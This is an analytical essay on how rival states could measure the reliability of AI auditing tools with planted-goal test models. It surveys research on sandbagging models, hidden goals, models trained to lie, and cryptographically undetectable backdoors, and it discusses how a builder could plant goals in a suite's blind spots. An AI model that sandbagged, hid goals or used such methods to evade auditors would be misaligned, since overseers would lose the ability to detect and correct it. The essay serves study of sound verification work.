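Planting a goal in a model can leave marks that come from the planting rather than the goal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 test models. They had trained 20 of them on documents containing false facts, and other researchers had made the other 13. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and averaged the difference between the two versions.

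The average difference often revealed the subject of the retraining, even though the text had nothing to do with it. The researchers translated the difference into the words it most resembled, and also amplified it while the model was writing. One model had learned to express a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers amplified the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

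They then gave the results to an AI investigator based on GPT-5. With these traces and five exchanges with the model, the investigator identified the broad aim of the retraining in 91 percent of cases. The best investigator without the traces did so in 39 percent, even with 50 exchanges. Details were harder to recover. The investigator with the traces scored at least four out of five for only 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the one without.

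Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If all the training examples concern one subject, the model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they removed the difference from three retrained models. All three became worse at predicting their retraining data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

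The traces largely disappeared when the retraining was broad. Teaching a model to chat about many subjects left little or no trace, and training it for a specialised field left a weaker trace than narrow retraining did. A goal that a model picked up by accident during broad training would therefore probably be harder to find this way than one planted by narrow retraining, though this is an inference, because the experiment did not include an accidental goal. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their own models may be easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely.

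The method also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison. In a joint suite, both states might have the base model, especially if its weights were public. In a real inspection, B could refuse to hand over earlier versions of its deployed model. The comparison need not be exact, since the method still worked when Minder and colleagues used a version from before chat training, but A would still need some earlier version. Such a tool could therefore have a high detection rate on the suite but be unusable on the models it was meant for.

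Builders can make test models more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Doing so considerably weakened the traces left by training, but in some cases the model also learned the planted facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without the model losing its planted goal. Sheshadri and colleagues instead vary the training methods, because nobody knows which one best imitates how hard a future model will be to inspect.

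Later work has reinforced these doubts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours can vary significantly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Researchers usually call test models "model organisms". *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a paper whose title states its finding, *The model organism lottery: Model organism interpretability strongly depends on training methodology*.

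### The sandbagging game

Unlike AuditBench's builders, who wanted a varied suite, the builders in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, were trying to defeat a particular team of auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which involved models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people supplied five models and chose the tasks for testing them. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

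Two of the five models were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the hidden ability. The other three were clean, but the red team had given two of them odd habits and disguised the third, a small model, as a larger one. A referee enforced limits on both sides. For example, the red team could not train its models against white-box detectors, and the clean models could lose no more than five percentage points of performance on the test tasks.

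In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also retrain them. The table shows how confident it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
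| Baobab | Clean, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three clean models and recommended Cedar, the other sandbagging model, as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, a clean model, but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. It therefore caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, while its false alarms fell from three to two. In both phases it flagged a larger share of the clean models than of the sandbagging ones, but five models and one blue team are far too few to estimate either rate.

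An earlier trial suggests how much the red team's effort mattered. In that trial, the red team made only a token attempt to win, and black-box methods mostly worked on its five simple models within 40 person-hours, although one of the two sandbagging models went undetected. The final game used different models, so this was not a controlled comparison.

The game shows that the builder influences the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. The clean models' odd habits misled both the people reading transcripts and a white-box detector meant to recognise deception. A state could make inspection look unreliable by filling its share of the suite with odd but harmless models, or make its own tool look precise by supplying clean models with no peculiarities. Models in actual use would probably fall between these extremes.

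Detection also depended on the access inspectors were given. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test task restored its full performance in every case. This training sometimes improved clean models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for proving it had occurred. Later analysis indicated that the blue team could have caught Oak and cleared Yew this way with more time. To use this technique, a state would need permission to retrain a copy of its rival's model, which is a larger concession than letting inspectors ask questions.

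Taylor and colleagues point out that planted sandbagging could be harder or easier to catch than natural sandbagging. Their red team trained the models to underperform directly, so the models did not need to write out any reasoning about it that an auditor could read. But the abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. It is therefore unclear whether detection rates for planted sandbagging overstate or understate those for natural sandbagging, whereas the evidence on narrow retraining suggests that planted goals are easier to find. A state could not correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from its measured detection rate.

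### What the auditor is told

Builders also affect how hard a planted goal is to find by what they tell the auditors. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 game and AuditBench's investigator all knew there was something to find, but an inspector examining a rival's model would not know whether there was.

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, varied this information over six rounds. In each round, a red team supplied two similar models and offered hints to a blue team, which tried to work out which one had an undesired behaviour. In the first round the models classified images, and the faulty one labelled any picture containing a small red triangle as a truck. The blue team's best method picked the faulty model in 82 percent of pairs without a hint, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It was right in every pair once it concentrated on images classed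 as trucks. Even then, it identified the faulty model without revealing what was wrong with it, because it never reconstructed the triangle.

Hints mattered more for the language models. One had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. Standard benchmark questions showed only that it was more likely to get science wrong. After the red team suggested asking for stories about a person with cancer, the blue team noticed that the model tended to give the stories happy endings. Hints did not always help, and in one round the blue team extracted a model's secret instructions without one. Balappanawar and colleagues still concluded that effective audits of language models need some clue about the undesired behaviour.

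Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits largely missed narrow political loyalties. Detection improved when the auditor knew whom the model favoured, but it remained low.

A state inspecting its rival would have some idea of whom a disloyal model might serve, since the rival government is the obvious candidate. It would have no such clue about a goal the model had acquired by accident or one an insider had planted for someone else. The same tool could therefore have a different detection rate in each case. If A told its inspectors the beneficiary during calibration, the measured rate would apply only to inspections in which they had already guessed the beneficiary correctly.

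## How a builder can favour its own tools

A hint about whom a disloyal model serves can help any inspector who receives it, but many of a builder's other choices mainly help its own side's tools, whether or not the builder intends this.

### Tools tied to a base model

Engineers train a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into readable features, on the activations of one model. The choice of base model therefore decides whose autoencoders are ready to use. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used autoencoders that the company Goodfire had already published for Llama 3.3 70B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not for Qwen3-14B, AuditBench's smaller base model. Both states can use published autoencoders, so an advantage would come from those a state had trained privately.

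A state with autoencoders for a base model could probably use them on test models built from that model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on a base model with others trained on its chatbot version. The two sets worked almost equally well on the chatbot, except at the deepest layer. Both models fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not hold for ordinary chatbots.

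A rival could catch up if it had enough notice. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that an autoencoder for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B took 116 hours on one A100, an Nvidia AI chip. At that rate, all 28 layers would take about 3,250 chip-hours, or less than a day and a half on 100 chips. One layer of another small Qwen model took 352 chip-hours, so the computing time is hard to predict. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of autoencoders for Qwen3 models that needed only 14 chips. Larger models would need more computing time, but a state with its own AI industry could provide it. Engineers also need time to make the output usable. Sheshadri and colleagues had to add several stages of filtering before their investigator could work with it.

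The head start may also be of little use. In AuditBench, autoencoders hardly helped on any of the four types of test model. They did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, in the easiest type. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain conversation and 8 with autoencoders, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

### Tools that fit a builder's habits

A tool's success can also depend on how the builder trained its models. Text continuation, for example, matched the format of AuditBench's document-trained models. In another case, models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which the investigator rarely discovered through plain conversation. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14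 of 16 on another. The tool had revealed what kind of training data the builders used, and different data might have left no such clue.

Developers strengthen this fit when they refine tools on their own test models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, none of which had been trained with KTO, the harsher method of training models not to confess. This may be one reason their white-box tools did badly on KTO models, although those models may simply have been harder to inspect.

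The clearest evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. From 2019, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a programme in which outside teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a detector that never runs the model it examines. They gave it 120 to 288 labelled models in each of the seven TrojAI rounds they used. Where the models shared a base model, they subtracted its weights. They then selected the weights that best separated the backdoored models from the clean ones and fitted a simple classifier to them. The detector worked well on most of the competition sets they tried.

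It is less clear why such detectors work. In one round, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weights predicted whether it had a backdoor no better than chance, even though a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger and so might be expected to have larger weights. A classifier given the sizes for each part of the network was right 64 percent of the time, and they had no strong explanation for this. Such a detector could be picking up the builder's way of planting backdoors.

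If inspection relied on detectors trained on labelled models, it would favour the state that had built the most models. State A could train a detector on hundreds of its own, while State B would have only the few that A had contributed to the suite. A's detector might then fail on B's models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets available. It adds that techniques developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another and took significant work to adapt.

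### Goals, languages and political settings

Builders of test models tend to plant the goals they worry about. Five of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concern AI itself or the people who study it, including inventing citations about AI safety and hiding messages about AI welfare in training data. Officials in another country would probably have chosen different behaviours.

Tools contain similar assumptions. Petri started from 106 instructions that mostly put the model in situations where it could commit serious sabotage. Investigators who read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. In half of the runs with reports, their questions tested ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. A suite full of models inclined to sabotage should therefore suit Petri better than one full of models inclined to flatter.

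Language could matter in the same way, though this is an inference. The autoencoders in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* learned their features from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. They might represent a goal poorly if it appeared only in Chinese conversations about provincial politics. An inspector who didn't follow those politics could also miss the slant in an answer. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors did better when they knew whom a model favoured, which is consistent with this. A builder could exploit this by choosing settings its own staff know well, but it might choose them simply because its staff can write about them.

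### Private marks

A builder could also mark its test models with a pattern that only its own tool recognises. The tool would then read the mark instead of finding the goal.

Marks can be used innocently, to prove who made a network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that the trainer of certain networks can embed a secret pattern for this purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else could produce a valid proof, even with access to all the weights. The pattern has almost no effect on the network's ordinary behaviour.

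A mark that only separated test models from clean ones would mainly reduce false alarms. To raise the detection rate, it would also have to reveal which goal the model had. Suppose A builds half the suite, every goal is dormant until triggered, and tool A finds 20 percent of such goals without help from marks. If marks let it identify every goal in A's half, its overall detection rate rises to 60 percent. It still finds only 20 percent of the goals in the models B deploys, which carry no marks.

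B might believe this score, though A would not. With the gains and penalties used earlier, a detection rate above one third deters cheating, so B would keep the rules if it believed the 60 percent figure, even though the tool is weak. B could discover the weakness by testing the tool on models it had built itself, if A gave it a copy. Reading the tool's code might not be enough, because if the tool were itself an AI model, its response to marks could be a hidden behaviour of the kind the states were trying to find.

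### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Work in cryptography suggests that a rival might be unable to find some marks or planted behaviours at all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get the decision they want on any application by changing a few minor details.

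They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For every efficient test *T*, the difference

|Pr(*T* flags a backdoored model) − Pr(*T* flags an honest model)|

must be negligible. In the language of inspection, the tool flags backdoored models no more often than it raises false alarms. If it flags 10 percent of clean models, it also flags about 10 percent of backdoored ones. A clean verdict then tells A nothing, and a 20 percent suspicion before the inspection is still 20 percent afterwards.

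Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that a builder can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only from black-box tests. The method uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

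The second result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, one based on random features and one with a single hidden layer. Both proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For the random-feature network, these are lattice problems, which also underlie newer forms of encryption.

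The theorem concerns classifiers, and its white-box part covers networks far simpler than a modern chatbot, so it does not show that hidden goals in language models are undetectable. It shows that a trainer can plant such a backdoor, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Most importantly, the backdoor must have no noticeable effect on ordinary inputs. A model that flatters users or favours Russia in everyday conversation gives different answers from an honest model, and a test can look for the difference. The theorem is therefore relevant only to goals that stay hidden until a secret trigger appears.

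Bogdanov and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks that meet certain restrictions. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, so that an inspector cannot trigger the hidden behaviour without the key.

### When the builder uses only training data

Whether a backdoor can stay secret may depend on how the builder plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines backdoors that a builder plants only by labelling some training examples as triggers and teaching the model to respond badly to them. A secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and nothing else in the training depends on that rule.

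Kaneko's proof depends on the model having to learn the rule from the labelled examples. If the builder's training method can learn the rule, an inspector with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same method. The builder cannot plant a rule this way if no efficient method can learn it.

Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. When the rule was easy and depended on one secret position in the list, the builder's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the inspector's with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule was hard and combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were about 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing. The builder's models had partly memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

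This matters less in practice because the inspector needs trigger examples. In a further experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases. With three to eight phrases, the inspector needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed. The builder of a joint suite could hand over trigger examples after the scoring, but a state that had hidden a goal in a deployed model would not.

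The proof also does not cover a builder who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. It does not cover AuditBench's document-trained models either, because their builders wrote the training texts around the planted behaviour instead of only labelling examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If inspectors cannot find a backdoor, they may still be able to disable it. They could train the model a little further, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the defender knows how large a change to the input the backdoor needs, but a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed method would also help, provided that the random numbers used in training came from a source the trainer could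 not control.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see. The method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds most numbers correctly but fails on some inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, so the result doesn't depend on any one input that the program might get wrong.

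If a model's correct answers lie close to a straight-line relationship, the user can estimate the correct answer to a suspicious input by querying random points on a line through it and extrapolating. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is unlikely to affect those points. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results where the correct answers are close to a polynomial or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no variables, but they describe their results as preliminary evidence. Nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended questions have any such structure. In TrojAI, attempts to remove backdoors reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues report that defenders could not be certain a model was clean afterwards.

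Removal would also change what the two states were agreeing to. It does not show whether B hid a goal, so it has no detection rate and cannot deter B with the risk of exposure. It could still protect both states from goals that neither wanted. A state that had planted a goal on purpose would have no reason to remove it, so its rival would need proof that the state had applied the removal method to the model it actually used.

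### Honest expertise and deliberate favouring

Suppose A's tool finds 80 percent of the goals in A's models and 50 percent of those in B's. The scores would be the same whether A's engineers understood their own base model and training methods better or A had marked its models.

A large gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose B starts with a 20 percent suspicion that A tilted the suite, and that a gap of 30 points or more appears in 90 percent of tilted suites and 60 percent of honest ones. Seeing such a gap would raise B's suspicion only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but the AuditBench results suggest that honest habits can produce large gaps. A small gap would not show that A was honest either, because a careful cheat could mark only a few models.

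A builder who discovers an accidental advantage and keeps quiet about it falls between these two cases. Sheshadri and colleagues reported the match between their best tool and their training documents, but a state negotiating over which tool to adopt would have a reason not to report one. The bias would have begun by accident, but the state would be choosing to leave it in place, much as American officials kept using a seismic correction they had reason to think was too small.

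B could ask tool A to show its evidence, but a tool can easily collect evidence once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. When the investigator in AuditBench saw invented users from Anthropic, it asked the model how it treated users from different AI companies, and anyone could check the answers. A tool that had read the goal from a mark could ask the same kind of questions and present the replies as the way it discovered the goal.

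It can also be unclear whether a model is clean. The TrojAI programme found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that work like planted triggers but come from misleading patterns in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. If A's tool flagged one of B's supposedly clean models for such a weakness, B could call it a false alarm, while A could say that B had mislabelled the model.

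For calibration, A's motive matters less than whether its advantage would carry over to the models B deploys. If B builds those models on a base model for which A has good autoencoders, that part of the advantage will carry over, and A should count it. An advantage that comes from A's own training habits will shrink or disappear on B's models, even if A acquired it honestly.

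## How tools come to fit the test suite

A tool can also score too well on test models that the other side built. Once a suite exists, developers practise on it, and a tool's score can rise while its performance on unfamiliar models stays the same. Developers may tune a tool on test models whose planted goals they know, or produce many versions and keep whichever scores best. The suite may also omit the goals that matter, in which case a tool can score well without tuning or lucky selection and still be useless against a rival. Scoring the tool again on fresh test models with the same kinds of goal would reveal the effects of tuning and lucky selection, but not the omission.

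### Tuning on known test models

When developers adjust a tool until it works on a particular set of examples, they may fit it to peculiarities of those examples that other models lack, which statisticians call overfitting. TrojAI, the US programme on backdoor detection, provides good evidence of this because government testers kept some models hidden from the competing teams. Each team trained its detector on labelled models and sent it to the testers, who ran it on a hidden test set. The testers also ran the best detectors on a separate holdout set.

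Reese and colleagues compared results on all three sets from a 2021 round on image classifiers. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the programme's target. Teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not learned what was in the test set by submitting detectors repeatedly.

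The testers also tried detectors from three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors got better at handling other rounds' models with each round, so experience with more kinds of model seems to have helped. But the same testers had built all three sets of models, and models from two rival states would probably differ more.

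AuditBench's final scores include the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools. One of the 12 was the model with a bias against AI regulation, so tuning may partly explain why sparse autoencoders helped with it. The models that favoured Anthropic researchers were not among the 12, so tuning on them cannot explain why having them write the user's messages worked so well.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

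Two 2026 studies measured how much accuracy lie detectors lose on unfamiliar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to judge whether they had lied in a conversation. In one type of lie, a model playing a company's spokesperson contradicted something it had said when asked neutrally. The researchers trained the detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. They measured how often a detector gave a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time.

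This figure rose from 60 to 95 percent on types of lie included in the training, but reached only 70 to 75 percent on new types, barely better than asking the untrained model. More varied training data did not help. The detectors seemed to have learned surface features. Training on models that falsely denied one ability helped with models that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. About a quarter of the labels changed when the researchers had another AI check them, so some apparent failures may have been labeling errors.

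Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 test models, some adapted from AuditBench, that were trained to deny a hidden behaviour. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it identifies correctly. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
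|---|---|---|
| Reads activations, trained on statements of fact | 85% | 52% |
| Reads activations after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Asks unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

The researchers then instructed ordinary models to behave like two of the test models. The fact-based detector and the one that asks unrelated questions did poorly on these models too, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The detector that asks "did you lie?" still scored 85 percent, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training.

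A fourth detector, another AI that read the model's written reasoning, did much better on the trained models, at 82 percent. But the builders had kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so their way of checking the test models favoured a tool that reads reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Cooney and colleagues also looked at seven families of published test models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A lie detector may therefore do well on such models by detecting something other than lies, or do badly without being at fault.

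Other tools seem to carry over better. Introspection adapters, the add-ons that train a model to report behaviours it has learned, also work on models trained in very different ways, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. *MechAudit-40* (2026) describes a white-box detector of attacks on language models. It caught between 69 and 92 percent of attacks of kinds missing from its training, depending on the model under attack, with false-alarm rates below 2 percent. But the researchers first had to measure how each model behaved when it was not under attack. If a detector of hidden goals needed a similar baseline, A would have to obtain examples of B's model behaving innocently, and could not be sure that they were innocent.

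### When the answers are public

A tool can also learn the answers by accident. Many inspection tools now include an AI investigator, a model trained on vast amounts of text from the internet. If someone has published the suite's answer key, that text may include it, a problem researchers call contamination.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 problems from public software projects, in which a model has to fix code without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's solution or the exact wording of the task. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. The audit also found evidence that models were more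 likely to solve problems they had seen in training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them.

Errors in the tests gave contaminated models a greater advantage. Of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that required details the problem never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original solution could pass these tests, while one that wrote a different correct solution could fail. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were also broken.

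AuditBench could become contaminated in the same way, because its models, training data and list of 14 behaviours are public. An investigator gets ten guesses per model, so a future investigator that remembered the list could name ten behaviours at random, without examining the model, and be right 71 percent of the time. The best tool in the original comparison reached 58 percent. Tests on clean models, which have none of the behaviours, would reveal the guessing because the investigator would report ten behaviours there too, but AuditBench's scores don't include such tests.

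### Choosing the best of many versions

Selection can raise a score even if no version of the tool has learned anything about the suite. Suppose A's tool has a true detection rate of 50 percent and the suite has 20 test models. The score will vary by luck, with a standard error (the typical size of the variation) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. Now suppose A makes 20 equally good versions, and luck affects each one independently. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so A can expect its best version to score about 71 percent. The table shows how this figure changes with the number of versions and the size of the suite.

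| Test models in the suite | One version | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| 50 | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| 200 | 50% | 54% | 57% |

The effect is smaller if the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same models, as slight variations on one tool would. If they all gave identical results, choosing among them would make no difference.

A lucky score could hide the fact that a tool is too weak to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a tool had to find one hidden goal in three to make cheating unprofitable. If every version found only 25 percent of hidden goals, the best of 20 would score about 44 percent on average. On fresh test models, that version would average only 25 percent. B might take the drop as proof that A had cheated, but it would occur even if A's engineers had kept their best-scoring version in good faith.

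Companies have used this effect on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. Experiments on the site and simulations showed that publishing only the best result inflates ratings.

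Frequent testing also gave companies data for tuning their models. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights received less than a third between them. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, so they had a stake in the dispute.

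By analogy, the state that submitted more versions to a joint suite would have more chances of a lucky score and learn more about the test models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result. If A had to disclose all 20 scores in the example, B could average them and get about 50 percent. Disclosure would not help if A had its own copy of the suite, because A could test its versions privately and submit only the best one.

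### Why 56 test models can count as 14

Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. Suppose a tool finds the planted goal in all *n* test models, and the results are independent. If the tool's true miss rate were *u*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *u*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is about 5 percent for 56 models and about 19 percent for 14. To lower it to 1 percent, the states would need 299 independent models.

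AuditBench's 56 models are 14 behaviours, each planted in four versions. If a tool that recognises flattery in one version always recognises it in the other three, those three add no information, and the suite is effectively a sample of 14. In practice, the results varied widely with the training method, so the effective number is probably higher. A common approximation is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

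where *m* is the number of versions of each behaviour and *r* is the correlation between results on versions of the same behaviour. With a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22, and the bound is about 13 percent.

The difference affects how much A can trust a clean verdict. With the earlier 20 percent suspicion and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the risk remaining after a clean verdict would be about 1.4 percent if the miss rate were 5 percent, and about 5 percent if it were 19 percent. Making four versions of one goal is probably easier than making four different goals, so a state could offer an impressive number of test models without adding much evidence.

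The effective number also depends on what A wants to know. All 56 models started from the same Llama model. They count as a single case when A wants to know whether a tool works on other base models, and with *n* = 1 the upper bound is 95 percent. Similarly, hundreds of test models built by two states would represent only two builders.

### Goals the suite leaves out

These bounds apply only to the kinds of goal in the suite. AuditBench includes a model that favours Russia's interests, but none that favours those of the United States or China. None of its 14 behaviours depends on a secret trigger phrase or involves hiding an ability. A tool could find all 14 and still miss every goal of the missing kinds. In the lie-detection experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, detectors trained on other types of lie found it almost impossible to catch sandbagging (hiding an ability), so a high score on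 those other types would not have shown that a detector could catch it.

Builders can easily leave such gaps by accident, because they need goals that they can plant reliably and confirm. Cooney and colleagues excluded one of their planned test models because it would not lie consistently enough. They also describe a circularity in building test models for lie detection, since showing that a model secretly believes something other than what it says requires detecting the lie in at least some setting. The suite therefore cannot include lies that nobody can yet detect in any setting, which are the ones a state would most want to know about, and adding more test models would not solve this.

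### Overfitting on purpose

Developers inside a company usually want to avoid overfitting a tool to the test suite because they will depend on the tool themselves. A state may want the opposite if both sides use the suite results to choose which tools to certify, or formally accept, for inspections. If state A's tool became the common standard, state B's inspectors would use it on A's models. A would then gain if the tool performed well on the suite and badly elsewhere, and it could keep a better one for its own use.

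The simplest method would be to have the tool recognise each known test model and look up the answer. B could catch this by slightly changing a test model while leaving its planted goal intact. Tuning the tool to the suite's general style would be harder to expose, since honest engineers tune their tools too. A could also choose, from 20 versions of the tool, one that scored well by luck, and present this as ordinary development. As with builder advantage, a large drop in the tool's score on unfamiliar models would be only weak evidence of bad faith.

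If B planned to hide goals in its own models, it might accept an overfitted tool as readily as a flattering suite.

### The suite as a guide to blind spots

A state that knows the suite also knows which goals the certified tools have never been tried on, and could choose one of those goals to plant in a model. This knowledge matters little for goals that models acquire by accident, since nobody chooses those to avoid detection.

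If the states publish results for each goal, a state that wants to hide a goal from inspectors may not have to look outside the suite to learn what kind the tools miss. In AuditBench, for example, plain conversation exposed excessive concern for animal welfare far more often than a habit of agreeing with mistaken users. A state that expected inspectors to use plain conversation would choose a goal that resembled the habit of agreeing.

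An omitted goal is a riskier choice, because a tool that hasn't been tried on it might still find it. Suppose B thinks that tool A is equally likely to find 80 percent of goals of some omitted kind or none of them. The average is 40 percent, above the one-third threshold, so B would expect to lose by cheating. If B had a copy of the tool, it could test the tool on its own trial model with such a goal planted in it. If the tool found nothing after repeated trials, B could cheat with little fear of discovery. Otherwise, it could try another goal.

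B has a legitimate reason to ask for a copy of A's tool. B could run it on its own models to check for secret marks or overfitting, but would also learn which goals the tool misses. If A refused, B would have to accept A's account of how well the tool works.

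## Building the test models jointly

Two states that distrust each other's test models could share the work of building them. They could train every model together, each contribute half the suite, or build models only for each other's tools. No rival states are known to have tried any of these. The closest precedents are a competition between computer programs and two arms control projects, one of them between the United States and the Soviet Union.

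### Training every model together

Under joint training, engineers from both states would form one team. They would choose a base model whose weights both states could examine, agree on a goal for it, approve the training data, and run the training on computers that both states could monitor. After checking that the model had acquired the goal, they would sign a record of that goal. Either state would then find it hard to dispute what the goal was or accuse the other of mislabelling a clean model.

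Private marks would also become harder to add, since A's engineers would have to get them past B's. Besides watching the data, the team would need random numbers that neither side could control, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in some simple networks by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Each side could lock in a secret number before seeing the other's, and the team could then combine the two. The result would be random as long as at least one side had chosen its number at random.

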